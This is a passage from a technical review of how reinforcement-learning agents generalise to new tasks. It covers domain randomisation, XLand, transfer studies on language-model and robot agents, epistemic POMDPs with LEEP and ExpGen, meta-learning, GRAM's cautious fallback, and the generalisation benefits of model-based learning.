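Domain randomisation changes the simulator itself, so it can vary the dynamics as well as the appearance. Roboticists use it to prepare policies for real machines. They list the properties they are unsure of, such as friction, mass or lighting, and choose a range for each. At the start of every training episode, the simulator draws new values from these ranges. They hope the real world will then resemble another draw from these ranges. The coloured rectangles in CoinRun closely resemble the visual form of this method.

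Randomising something that the agent can't observe may make its policy less accurate. Suppose a robot has to slide a puck exactly 1 metre, and a push of strength f moves it f/μ metres, where the friction μ is 0.5 or 1 with equal probability. A policy that observes μ uses a push of 0.5 or 1 and never misses. A policy that gets one push and can't observe μ has to compromise. The push with the smallest average squared error is 0.6, which sends the puck 1.2 metres on the slippery floor and 0.6 metres on the rough one. This policy is robust, in that it never misses by more than 40 centimetres, but it misses on both floors. A wider range of friction values is more likely to include the real one, but it makes the compromise worse. Policies that can estimate the friction as they act avoid this trade-off.

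Researchers have also applied the idea to agents built on language models. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), which compares training environments for such agents, recommends lightly randomising the state when the domain an agent will work in is unknown. It also found that giving the agent richer information about the state was enough on its own to make it more robust in new domains.

### Training on generated games

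Procgen varies the levels of each game but keeps the game's goal. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) varies the goals too. It introduces XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a task combines a landscape, a game and a set of other players. A generator shapes the terrain and places objects in it, in three colours and four shapes. Each player's goal consists of simple conditions, such as being near a purple sphere or holding a yellow cube, joined by AND, OR and NOT. In hide and seek, for example, the seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is to stay out of the seeker's sight.

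The agent receives its goal as input along with the image, and earns a reward of 1 for every step in which the goal is met. This avoids much of the problem Irpan and Song raised, because the agent can tell what each task rewards.

The final agent had trained on about 700,000 games. Stooke and colleagues tested it on 11,746 tasks it had not seen in training, and it earned some reward in 95% of them, including all those people could solve. It also played versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that the researchers had written by hand and kept out of training.

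An agent can earn some reward by succeeding on only one step out of 900, so the researchers also used a stricter measure. They divided the agent's score on each task by an estimate of the best possible score, taken from the strongest mixture of trained agents. The final agent reached at least 82% of this estimate on nine tenths of the tasks and at least 112% on half of them. Scores can exceed 100% because the agents used for the estimate were not perfect.

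Variety alone did not produce this result. Training on a fixed distribution of tasks failed, because most random tasks were either too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. The system therefore proposed tasks and tried each one ten times with the agent and ten times with random play. It kept a task only if

- the agent did not already do well on it,
- the agent reliably beat random play, and
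- random play scored badly.

The thresholds for these checks changed during training. Several agents trained at once, each with its own thresholds, and the system copied the settings and weights of those that did better in every respect. In the first two of five rounds, agents also earned reward for achieving a goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again, which led them to experiment with their surroundings. With all these methods, an agent earned some reward on 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps. Without the task selection and the do-and-undo reward, it learned nothing useful.

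This makes the effect of breadth harder to isolate in XLand than in CoinRun. Each round also began with new agents imitating the best agent of the previous round, and Lyle and colleagues found that this kind of distillation can improve generalisation without any new tasks. XLand does show that a policy network trained for long-run return can play thousands of unfamiliar games with no further training, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such training inevitably produces narrow policies.

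The designers deliberately gave every task the same controls, the same physics and the same short list of conditions, so the unfamiliar games presented the agent with new combinations of familiar parts but never with new physics. On tasks where the agent's first attempts were poor, 100 million further training steps, or about 30 minutes of computing, often raised its score a great deal. Agents that started from scratch on the same tasks often failed completely.

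### Breadth before reinforcement learning

A generator covers only what its designers think to vary. A pretrained language model gets its breadth from learning to predict text on almost every subject before reinforcement learning begins. It may therefore have learned that a stopped car is harmless before it plays a single game. It is still uncertain how far the reinforcement learning itself transfers to tasks that it did not include.

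In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on one of five text environments and tested them on all five. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), Minecraft recipes (TextCraft), household chores (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). The algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average.

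Skills carried over well within an environment. After the 7-billion-parameter model trained on only the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Transfer between environments was much weaker. Averaged over the five choices of training environment, this model gained 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others.

Some individual scores changed much more than the average, in both directions. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, and Xi and colleagues point out that both environments reward good search queries. Training on BabyAI lowered it to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and the researchers found that the model came to depend on the list, which other environments don't provide. Relying on the list is the same kind of shortcut as relying on the opponent's paddle in Pong, and pretraining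 on a vast range of text did not prevent it.

Training in a second environment did not reliably improve scores in unseen ones. A model trained on TextCraft scored 38.3 in WebShop, but only 23.0 after further training on BabyAI. Training on all five environments at once gave good results in all five, but left no unseen environment to test on.

In *Rollout-Time Intervention*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied newer models and more realistic work. They took 20 hard tasks from Claw-Eval, a benchmark of office work, research and document analysis, and made eight variants of each with different names, dates and numbers. They used GRPO to train a 9-billion-parameter model on the 160 variants, then tested it on the 20 originals and 179 other tasks. Its success rate rose from 26.3% to 52.5% on the originals, but only from 54.3% to 56.6% on the others.

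Their own method, RTI, did better on both, with success rates of 85.0% on the 20 originals and 62.9% on the other tasks. When every attempt at a task fails, a copy of the model with access to the grading criteria rewrites the steps that went wrong. Another copy rejects rewrites that give away the answer, and a filter removes those the model would have been very unlikely to produce itself. The model then trains on the corrected attempts that succeed.

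The researchers chose the 20 tasks because the untrained model usually failed them, which left more room for improvement. GRPO closed 36% of the gap to a perfect score on the trained families and 5% on the others, while RTI closed 80% and 19%. Measured this way, the difference between the trained families and the others is smaller but still large. Chen and colleagues add that some of the 179 tasks can't be solved, for instance because a web page is no longer accessible, which lowers the percentages for the other families.

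Transfer was considerably better in a study of robot policies, *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took two pretrained models that turn images and instructions into movements, π0 and π0.5, and trained them further with reinforcement learning on 45 tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Success on five other MetaWorld tasks rose from 49.9% to 69.9% for π0 and from 41.2% to 59.3% for π0.5. The models already succeeded nearly half the time before this training, so the five tasks can't have been very unfamiliar to them.

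In a second test, the robot had to complete five instructions in a row in scene D of CALVIN, a simulated tabletop. Only the scenes used for reinforcement learning differed, and these were either D itself or three other scenes. The starting policy and the test scene stayed the same, so trained and untrained conditions are easy to compare. The table lists the gains from all these experiments, in percentage points or points out of 100.

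| Study | Model and method | Gain where trained | Gain where not trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, five text environments | 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 50.7 | 3.3 |
| Xi and colleagues, five text environments | 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 41.5 | 3.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, Claw-Eval | 9 billion parameters, GRPO | 26.3 | 2.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, Claw-Eval | 9 billion parameters, RTI | 58.8 | 8.6 |
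| Ma and colleagues, MetaWorld | π0, their method | 37.8 | 20.0 |
| Ma and colleagues, MetaWorld | π0.5, their method | 29.0 | 18.1 |
| Ma and colleagues, CALVIN | π0, their method | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| Ma and colleagues, CALVIN | π0.5, their method | 27.9 | 20.8 |

The MetaWorld gains on training tasks come from separate runs on all 50 tasks, so those two rows are only roughly comparable. Even so, the robot policies kept half or more of their gains on new tasks and scenes, while the language models kept between about 7% and 15%. This is probably because the robot's body and controls stayed the same, whereas each text environment has its own commands and error messages. ALFWorld, for example, returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action. Part of a model's large gain there probably comes just from learning which commands work.

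Reinforcement learning can also destroy breadth that a model already has. Ma and colleagues gave a policy that knew two routes to a target a slightly higher reward for the shorter one. Ordinary training for reward concentrated 95% of its successful runs on that route, and when the researchers blocked it, the policy failed. Their alternative compares several attempts from the same starting point and moves the policy towards choosing attempt i with a probability proportional to

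e^(βRᵢ)

where Rᵢ is the attempt's reward, rescaled within the group, and β sets how strongly the policy should prefer higher rewards. Routes with similar rewards then get similar probabilities. The resulting policy split its runs 55 to 45 and still reached the target by the longer route after the block. On the unseen MetaWorld tasks, this method beat ordinary reward training by 4.4 points with π0 and 11.5 points with π0.5. So an agent may need a range of solutions as well as a range of tasks.

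The language models in these experiments are small. Leading models are far more capable, and a single one can write software, search the web and answer questions on almost any subject.

No agent trained on a single game is nearly as versatile, so this is the best practical argument for training on many kinds of task. It is weaker evidence that too little variety causes the failures, because these models differ from an Atari agent in size, architecture and training method as well as in the variety of their data. They also get a great deal of practice with software.

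### Trial and error against imitation

An agent can also get variety from its own mistakes. Song (2025), in *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, compared PPO with behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy an expert's action in each state. Both kinds of agent learned visual navigation in Habitat's simulated environments. PPO did better both on new combinations of start and goal in familiar environments and in unfamiliar environments.

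Song measured the success rate and SPL, which weights each success by its directness (the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken). SPL therefore equals the success rate times the average directness of the successful runs. Given more expert data, behaviour cloning matched PPO's SPL in new situations but still had a clearly lower success rate, so its successful runs must have been more direct on average. For example, with invented numbers, a 60% success rate and an average directness of 0.9 give the same SPL, 0.54, as a 72% success rate and an average directness of 0.75.

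Song's explanation, summed up in the paper's title, is that good actions make an agent succeed and bad actions make it generalise. An imitator trained on optimal routes sees only the states along those routes, so one wrong turn puts it in a state its training never covered. A PPO agent spends much of its training in such states and learns which actions lead out of them. On this account, trial and error broadens the training distribution even when the set of environments stays the same. The comparison covers only one kind of task, though, and an imitator might generalise as well as PPO if the expert also demonstrated how to recover from mistakes.

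### Whether breadth only moves the boundary

The main objection to the breadth view is that an agent trained on a broader distribution may still fail just outside it. The CoinRun results show how easily researchers can miss this. The coin was always at the right-hand end, even for agents trained on unlimited levels, so a score of 98% on new levels could come from a policy that ignores coins and runs right. Langosco and colleagues' agents did roughly that. Testing on more levels from the same generator can't reveal such a policy, because the coin is at the right-hand end in all of them.

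Kirk and colleagues also criticise purely generated benchmarks, because if a seed controls everything at once, researchers can't vary the speed of the enemies while holding the layout fixed, and so can't find out which change an agent fails to handle. They recommend generators that let researchers set some factors directly. They doubt that any method can improve generalisation everywhere, because what helps with one kind of change may hurt with another. The BabyAI result is an example, since relying on the list of valid actions is sensible wherever there is one.

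Training agents on every case in advance is not feasible, because ten independent properties with ten values each already give 10 billion combinations. Training on a wide range of tasks can work only if agents that have seen a small fraction of the combinations can handle the rest. The XLand results suggest that they often can, but only for new mixtures of familiar parts. How the agent would cope with a new part, such as an object that obeys different physics, remains unknown from these results.

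Breadth seems to do more than move the boundary, because training does not always help most on the tasks that look most like the training tasks. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* found that training language-model agents on Sokoban, a block-pushing puzzle, improved their performance in SciWorld, a text environment about science, more than training on the more realistic household chores of ALFWorld did. Neither realism nor similarity of wording was the main factor, and the researchers recommend training environments that provide rich information and demand complex planning. They also found that having models reason step by step during reinforcement learning was crucial for preserving their performance in other domains, even though it did not always help in the training domain. Both findings suggest that some of what transfers is a general way of working.

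The study also found a drawback to choosing the mixture of data in advance. Extra supervised training before reinforcement learning protected the model from forgetting what that training had covered, but weakened generalisation to domains outside the mixture.

Defenders of breadth can rightly reply that every learner needs varied data, including Schema Networks and other one-step models. How much variety a given agent needs is a separate question. The deeper CoinRun network needed thousands of levels and 256 million steps to handle new layouts of one simple game. The Schema Network was given the game's entities, and it handled a raised paddle and a new wall after training on 100,000 frames of a single miniature version of Breakout.

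## The view that agents ignore their own uncertainty about the task

An agent will misjudge some new tasks no matter how many it trains on. Ghosh and colleagues argue that standard reinforcement learning makes these mistakes far more harmful than they need to be, because it looks for the policy that is best on the training tasks without accounting for how little those tasks reveal about the rest.

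Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in each zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in every zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that always marks the right enclosure. The robot can learn to read the maps of all its training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. If it then reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better in new zoos by looking through the windows, even though this was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

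Formally, nothing in this problem is hidden, because the map contains the information the robot needs. This differs from hidden gravity, where the observation lacks what the agent needs. But the robot has seen too few maps to read every new one, so in practice the otters' location is partly hidden from it. Uncertainty of this kind, which comes from limited data and would shrink with more, is called epistemic uncertainty.

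### The epistemic POMDP

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent sees only part of the state. Ghosh and colleagues construct a POMDP from the agent's uncertainty about the task. Let D be all the information gained from the training tasks, and let M be a complete hypothesis about how the whole family of tasks works, including levels the agent has never seen. The prior gives the probability of each hypothesis before training. Bayes' rule updates the prior to the posterior, P(M | D), which gives the probability of each hypothesis after training.

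Each episode of the epistemic POMDP begins with a random draw of one hypothesis from the posterior. The agent then plays in the world that this hypothesis describes. It observes the state as usual but never learns which hypothesis was drawn. The expected return of a policy π is therefore

J(π) = Σ P(M | D) · J_M(π), summed over the hypotheses

where J_M(π) is the policy's return if M is true.

If the real world is drawn from the prior, then after training the probability that M describes it is P(M | D). The formula then also gives the policy's expected return at test time, so the best policy in the epistemic POMDP has the highest expected test return of any policy. This guarantee covers only the average over all the worlds that fit the data, and it holds only if the prior is right.

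### Guessing until the answer is right

Suppose an agent has to name the garment in a picture. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong guess earns −1, and the agent has to guess again with the same picture. After training, the probability is 0.6 that the picture shows a shirt, 0.3 that it shows a coat and 0.1 that it shows a dress. The discount factor is 0.9.

If the agent had only one guess, this would be ordinary image classification, and the best answer would be "shirt". With repeated guesses, an agent that always says "shirt" earns 0 if it is right and −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −10 if it is wrong, so its expected return is 0.4 × (−10) = −4. An agent that rules out its wrong guesses says "shirt", then "coat", then "dress", so its expected return is 0.3 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−1.9) = −0.49.

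Elimination requires memory, because the picture looks the same after a wrong guess. An agent without memory can still avoid endless repetition by guessing at random. If it names the true garment with probability q at each step, its expected return is

−(1 − q) / (1 − 0.9(1 − q))

| Policy | If shirt | If coat | If dress | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "shirt" | 0 | −10 | −10 | −4.00 |
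| Each label one third of the time | −1.67 | −1.67 | −1.67 | −1.67 |
| Best random policy (52%, 33%, 15%) | −0.85 | −1.66 | −3.69 | −1.37 |
| Elimination | 0 | −1 | −1.90 | −0.49 |

Standard training leads to the first policy. Once the agent can label every training picture correctly, it never needs a second guess, so training no longer teaches it what to do after a mistake.

Ghosh and colleagues tested this on FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing in ten categories. They trained DQN on 10,000 pictures, allowing at most 20 guesses per picture, and gave it the result of every possible guess in advance so that poor exploration could not explain a failure. They compared it with two variants, one that made the same first guess as DQN and then guessed at random, and another that used a separately trained classifier to guess by elimination. All three did equally well on the training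 pictures, but DQN did worst on new ones. The comparison with the first variant best isolates the effect of how an agent responds to an error, because the two agents recognise pictures equally well and differ only in that response.

### What the best policy looks like

The garment example illustrates a general result. The best policy at test time usually needs memory, because what has happened so far in an episode is evidence about which hypothesis is true. Among policies without memory, the best one is usually random to some degree. *ECHO* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, constructs tasks of d steps and proves that a policy that tracks evidence from the episode always succeeds, while one that ignores it succeeds at most 2^(1−d) of the time, or one time in 512 for ten steps.

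A policy that is probably optimal can also be a bad choice. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that pressing a button earns 1 point per step, and the only alternative is that pressing loses 199 points per step. Always pressing is the best policy with 99% probability, but it loses 1 point per step on average, which is worse than choosing at random whether to press.

The best policy may even take actions that aren't best under any hypothesis. Suppose one button earns 1 point, another loses 2, and doing nothing earns 0, but the agent doesn't know which button is which. Under either hypothesis the best policy is to press the good button, but an agent without memory should do nothing, since each button loses half a point on average. Memory changes the best policy here, as it did in the game with reversed buttons. It doesn't in the zookeeper example if the robot has only one attempt. Looking through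 the windows is still the best choice then, even though reading the map correctly would be better in every possible zoo.

Making an agent more random is not enough. Ghosh and colleagues describe a branching path with a goal at either the far left or the far right. The agent returns to the start after every failure. The best policy without memory picks a side at random and keeps going in that direction, so it succeeds on half of its attempts. An agent that also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each later fork succeeds on 19% of attempts if there are ten forks and on 0.3% if there are 50. It should be random only at the first fork, where it is uncertain. In some simple problems a general bonus for randomness produces the right amount, which may partly explain why random actions helped in CoinRun.

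### LEEP

Nobody can compute the true posterior for a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with a method called LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP). It works as follows:

1. Draw several random samples of the training levels, with replacement, so that each sample leaves some levels out. Each sample stands for one hypothesis about the full range of levels.
2. Train a separate policy on each sample with PPO, and penalise it for differing from the combined policy.
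3. To form the combined policy, take for each action the highest probability that any of the policies gives it, then rescale these numbers so that they add up to 1.

Suppose three of four policies go left with probability 0.9 and the fourth goes right with probability 0.9. The highest probability is 0.9 for both directions, so the combined policy goes each way half the time. If all four go left with probability 0.9, so does the combined policy. The agent therefore acts more randomly where its policies disagree. However, LEEP's policies have no memory, so the method could at best reach −1.37 in the garment example.

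Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP with four policies on four Procgen games, each with 200 training levels. They chose games in which earlier agents had shown a large generalisation gap. LEEP clearly beat PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and it matched PPO in BigFish with less variation between runs. The four policies together used no more experience than the single PPO agent. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of the untrained network, while LEEP's did not.

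Ablations of LEEP, which remove or replace one part of the method at a time, suggest that each part contributes. Removing the penalty for disagreement between the four policies, or averaging their probabilities instead of taking the highest, made LEEP perform worse, though still better than PPO. Distral, a similarly structured method designed to speed up learning on several tasks, did not improve generalisation.

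Part of the benefit may be unrelated to uncertainty. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025) shows that averaging several networks, each trained to imitate the same policy, also improves performance on new tasks. Its explanation is that an average is less affected than a single network by irrelevant differences, such as the angle from which a robot arm approaches its target. This could explain the gain from four unlinked policies, but LEEP's further gain is harder to explain this way.

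LEEP did worse than PPO in most other games. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues tested it on all 16 in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023), with half as much training. It beat PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and BigFish but trailed it in the other 13, sometimes by a wide margin, as in StarPilot (3.2 against 24.9) and Miner (1.1 against 7.8). In these two games LEEP scored just as badly on the training levels, so it had failed to learn the games in the first place. With twice the training, it overtook PPO in Dodgeball and Jumper but still scored 0.8 in Miner.

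### Exploring when policies disagree

Random actions are an inefficient way to explore a maze. Zisselman and colleagues therefore trained an additional policy with memory and rewarded it for reaching places unlike those it had already seen in the episode. Their method, ExpGen, follows an ensemble of ten ordinary policies when enough of them agree on an action and switches to the exploring policy for a few steps when they don't. The table shows scores in Maze after training on 200 levels, where 10 means the agent solves every maze.

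| Method | Training mazes | New mazes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| PPO with memory | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| Ensemble, random actions on disagreement | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| LEEP | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| ExpGen | 9.6 | 8.2 |

All five methods solve almost all of the training mazes, so the differences on new mazes come from how the agent acts when it doesn't know the way. ExpGen succeeds because the skill of exploring transfers well. The exploring policy's score fell by only 1.7% between training mazes and new ones, whereas the score of a policy trained to reach the goal fell by 38.8%. An agent can memorise the route to the goal in each training maze, but much the same way of exploring works in all mazes.

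In many other games ExpGen added little to PPO. The number of policies that had to agree also varied by game, and in several games it was set to one, which in effect switches exploration off. Uncertainty can also be useful during training. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports better results on Procgen from agents that sought out states with high epistemic uncertainty.

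### Agents that infer the context as they act

A policy with memory can in principle learn to explore and adapt by itself. The usual training method is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. The agent faces a different task in each episode, without being told which, and trains to maximise reward over the whole episode, including the time it spends identifying the task. At test time, it adapts only by updating its memory.

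*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) explains why this should produce nearly the best possible behaviour. Training on random tasks maximises the average return over the tasks the agent might be facing, which is also what a Bayesian agent maximises. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) confirmed this in simple prediction and gambling tasks, where the trained networks' behaviour and internal computations were much like those of exact Bayesian agents.

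The result doesn't extend reliably to harder tasks. According to the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RL², the standard recurrent version, performed very poorly on simulated walking and robot manipulation, improving a little at first and then hardly at all. It still did better out of distribution than MAML, which adapts by further training. On a running task with unfamiliar target speeds, RL² scored about −150 and MAML no better than −400.

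Memory can also make memorisation easier. Zisselman and colleagues trained a policy with memory on 128 mazes in which it could see only its own position. It solved 85% of them, but on new mazes it did no better than a random policy. It had learned to work out from its first few moves which of the 128 mazes it was in. That is the best strategy if the training mazes are the only ones, so meta-learning had worked as intended. But a meta-learned agent is uncertain only about which training task it faces, whereas the epistemic POMDP also includes uncertainty about tasks outside the training set. The two kinds of uncertainty are similar only when the training set is very large, which again supports training on a wide range of tasks.

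An agent can also infer the context explicitly. In *Fast Adaptation to New Environments via Policy-Dynamics Value Functions* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020), one network summarises the dynamics from the first few steps of an episode, and another predicts how well any policy from a learned range would perform under those dynamics. The agent then uses the policy with the best predicted performance. This worked better than earlier transfer methods on simulated robots with new wind directions or limb lengths.

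*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025), from the company Skild AI, trained one policy with memory on a very broad range of randomly generated walking and wheeled robots, then tested it in simulation on ten real models it had never controlled. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how far the robot got towards a goal, the policy averaged 0.96 without any practice, close to the 0.99 of policies trained on each robot. A policy that received the robot's measurements but had a short memory scored 0.78. A recurrent network trained in the same way as LocoFormer scored only 0.37, so the design of the memory matters as much as its presence. On a real robot, the policy also coped with a locked knee, which training had not included.

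Another approach comes closer to the full epistemic POMDP. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), Ni, Derman and colleagues train several one-step models using only a fixed set of recorded data, then train a policy with memory inside all of them. In a simple test with two slot machines, the data covered only one machine, which paid out half of the time. A cautious agent always played the machine it knew. Their agent briefly tried the other one and then kept to whichever was better, so it won slightly less than the cautious agent when the unknown machine was worse and much more when it was better. On 33 standard datasets, the method was about as good as the leading cautious methods, and it set new records on seven. These tests use the same environment that produced the data, so they measure how well an agent handles gaps in its knowledge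 rather than a changed task.

### When the true task lies outside the prior

The theory guarantees good results only if the prior is right, and the prior often leaves out the changed task. The harm depends on the kind of error. If the agent in the garment example has its probabilities backwards and guesses "dress", then "coat", then "shirt", its expected return falls from −0.49 to −1.44, which is still much better than the −4 for always saying "shirt". But if the picture shows a bag, which the agent has ruled out from the start, it eliminates all three of its hypotheses. If it then starts again from the top of its list, it will never be right and its return is −10. An agent that picked at random from all four labels would average −2.31.

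*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) puts a limit on the damage for Thompson sampling, a method that repeatedly draws a hypothesis from the posterior and acts as if it were true. Compared with the same method under the right prior, the loss over H steps is at most

2 × H² × (distance between the two priors) × (range of average rewards)

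The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. With rewards between 0 and 1, ten steps and a distance of 0.01, the agent loses at most 2 points out of a possible 10. With 100 steps, the limit on the loss is 200 points, but the agent can earn at most 100, so the limit guarantees nothing. If the agent's prior gives zero probability to every task that can occur, the distance is 1 and the limit guarantees nothing for any number of steps. Over a very long period, a prior that gives the true task even a tiny probability is usually enough, because the evidence eventually corrects it, but a zero-shot test may last only one episode.

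Each of LEEP's hypotheses is a sample of the training levels, so none can contain anything those levels lack. In CoinRun, every sample would have the coin at the right-hand end, so all four policies could learn to run right and never disagree about it. An agent trained on a single version of Pong has only one level to sample from, so its policies would differ only through chance in training. Disagreement between policies reveals uncertainty only about things that differ between the samples or that the networks happen to learn differently.

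Defenders of the view can answer that this is a fault of the approximation. After training on CoinRun, a true Bayesian agent would still give some probability to both "the coin earns the reward" and "the end of the level earns the reward", since both fit the data equally well. It would therefore detour slightly to touch the coin on its way to the end. This answer is correct, but it requires a prior that contains both hypotheses, and the failures in CoinRun and Pong came from regularities that an agent's designers could easily have overlooked.

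Methods that infer the context can fail in the same way. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that CORRO, an earlier method of this kind, adapted adequately to tasks like those in its training data but much less well to tasks unlike them.

### GRAM's cautious fallback

*GRAM* (Queeney, Cai and colleagues, 2024; published in a robotics journal in 2026) presents a method for controlling walking robots that tries to detect unfamiliar conditions and falls back on cautious behaviour when it does. Exploring would be risky because a wrong step can make the robot fall. The policy is trained in simulation, where it receives a summary z of the context, such as the friction of the floor and the weight of the load. A real robot can't observe the context directly, so a second network learns to estimate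 z from the robot's last 16 time steps, about a third of a second.

The second network produces eight estimates, each with a different random input. Training brings the estimates together for familiar histories, but they can spread apart for unfamiliar ones. The policy then uses

z = α × (average estimate), with α = e^(−β·max(σ² − δ, 0))

where σ² measures the spread. The constants β and δ keep α at 1 for nine tenths of familiar histories and reduce it to 0.01 at a spread that only 1% of them exceed. When the spread is large, z is therefore close to zero. The researchers reserve that value for unknown conditions, and they train the policy to cope with them by having another network learn to push the robot in the most damaging direction.

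The table compares GRAM with three other methods: robust training, which always prepares for the worst case; contextual training, which estimates z but has no fallback; and domain randomisation. All four were trained on flat ground with loads of up to 3 kg. The moderate changes include a load of 6 kg and a slope of 5°, and the large ones include a load of 9 kg and a slope of 10°. Scores run from 0 to 1.

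| Method | Training conditions | Moderate changes | Large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| GRAM's training without its uncertainty mechanism | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Robust training | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Contextual training | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

GRAM is the only method that comes close to the best score in every column. But the second row shows that its measure of uncertainty contributes little. Under large changes, GRAM beats contextual training by 0.16, and it still does so by 0.13 without that measure. Most of the gain comes from training one policy on both ordinary and hostile conditions.

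Queeney and colleagues also ran 105 trials on a real four-legged robot. In four moderately difficult settings, every method always reached the goal, and GRAM was the fastest on average. In three hard settings (a 9 kg load, a slippery surface and a ramp onto foam), GRAM succeeded in all 15 of its trials, robust training in 12 and contextual training in 2. GRAM's lead over contextual training is too large to be luck, but its three-trial lead over robust training could easily be chance. The trials didn't include the version without the uncertainty mechanism, so we can't tell from them whether that mechanism helped.

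Which conditions count as unfamiliar also depends on the training. When training included loads of up to 9 kg, contextual training handled a 9 kg load best, robust training produced a needlessly cautious policy, and GRAM adapted to the load instead of falling back. In unfamiliar conditions, GRAM's performance depends on how well the pushes used in training represent what the robot encounters, and the researchers expect that it may fail in extreme conditions.

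## Does one-step prediction transfer better when all else is equal?

The Schema Network differed from A3C in its input, its rules and its use of planning, so its success in Breakout doesn't show how much one-step prediction contributed. In a cleaner test, two agents get the same experience and similar networks, but only one learns a model. It isn't obvious that this agent should do better, because the other agent's value function also generalises to new states, and a model can't add facts to the experience it was trained on.

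### What the same data can rule out

Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a reason. They compare two ways to learn values from the same list of recorded transitions:

- Keep every value function that satisfies Bellman's equation for those transitions. DQN does roughly this when it trains on a fixed store of experience until its estimates settle.
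- Discard every model that contradicts the transitions, then keep only the value functions that are optimal under one of the remaining models.

They prove that going through models never leaves more candidates than Bellman's equation alone, and sometimes leaves fewer.

The proof uses a small example, described here with lamps in place of binary digits. There are two lamps and three buttons. The agent makes three button presses, and the last earns a reward of 1 if both lamps are already on. The agent knows in advance that what happens to a lamp depends only on which button is pressed and whether that lamp is on. Each lamp therefore has six cases with two possible outcomes each, which makes 2⁶ = 64 possible rules per lamp and 64 × 64 = 4,096 combinations for both. In fact, the first button flips the first lamp, the second flips the second, and the third does nothing.

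Suppose the data contain only first presses, one for each button with both lamps off and one for each with both on. None of these six transitions earns a reward. But they cover all six cases for each lamp, so only one of the 4,096 models fits them. With this model, the agent can calculate that when both lamps are off at the start, the first button is worth 1 (without discounting), because it can press the second button next. The third button is worth 0.

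One possible value function is 1 when both lamps are on at the last press and 0 everywhere else. In each of the six transitions, the reward is 0 and the highest value in the next state is 0, so Bellman's equation holds. The agent's prior knowledge doesn't rule this function out either, because the function would be correct if every button turned both lamps off. But it can't help the agent choose a button, because it rates all three equally in every state. The data show exactly what the buttons do, but a learner that checks only Bellman's equation discards this information.

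One-step prediction loses its advantage if the model is a table with a separate, unrelated entry for each combination of state and action. Data about one entry then give no information about the others. Any value function that fits the recorded transitions would be correct under some way of filling in the missing entries. A model therefore helps only if its structure carries knowledge from one state to another, as the templates of a Schema Network do.

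The theorem assumes that transitions are deterministic, that the true model is among the candidates, and that both learners have the same prior knowledge. In practice, prior knowledge lies in the design of the network and is hard to equalise. Networks also don't learn by eliminating hypotheses, so experiments are needed to test whether they show the same advantage.

### Mazes with two walls

Young and colleagues began with mazes on a 3×3 grid. The goal was in the top left corner, and the agent lost 1 point for each step. Every agent's data included all possible moves in the mazes with one wall. The test mazes had two walls, and the researchers varied how much of these mazes the data covered.

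All three agents learned Q with DQN. One trained directly on the recorded transitions. The other two trained on transitions that a learned model generated from recorded states, one with one-step rollouts and the other with ten-step rollouts. Each agent ran with 30 random seeds and counted as a failure if most runs chose a wrong move in any cell of a test maze.

| Data from the two-wall mazes | No model | Model, 1 step | Model, 10 steps |
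|---|---|---|---|
| All moves | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Only moves along the path to the goal | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Only moves from the farthest cell | fails | fails | succeeds |
| None | fails | fails | fails |

When the data covered only the path to the goal, they contained no wrong turns. In one test maze, the agent has to move right from the bottom middle cell, but in every one-wall maze it is better to move up from there. DQN without a model carried this preference over to the new maze. The model could predict the results of the missing moves, because the result of a move depends only on the agent's position and whether the next cell has a wall. The network was an ordinary one, without this rule built in.

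If the data come only from the farthest cell, one imagined step adds nothing because the data already include every move from that cell. Ten imagined steps can reach the goal and so reconstruct the whole route.

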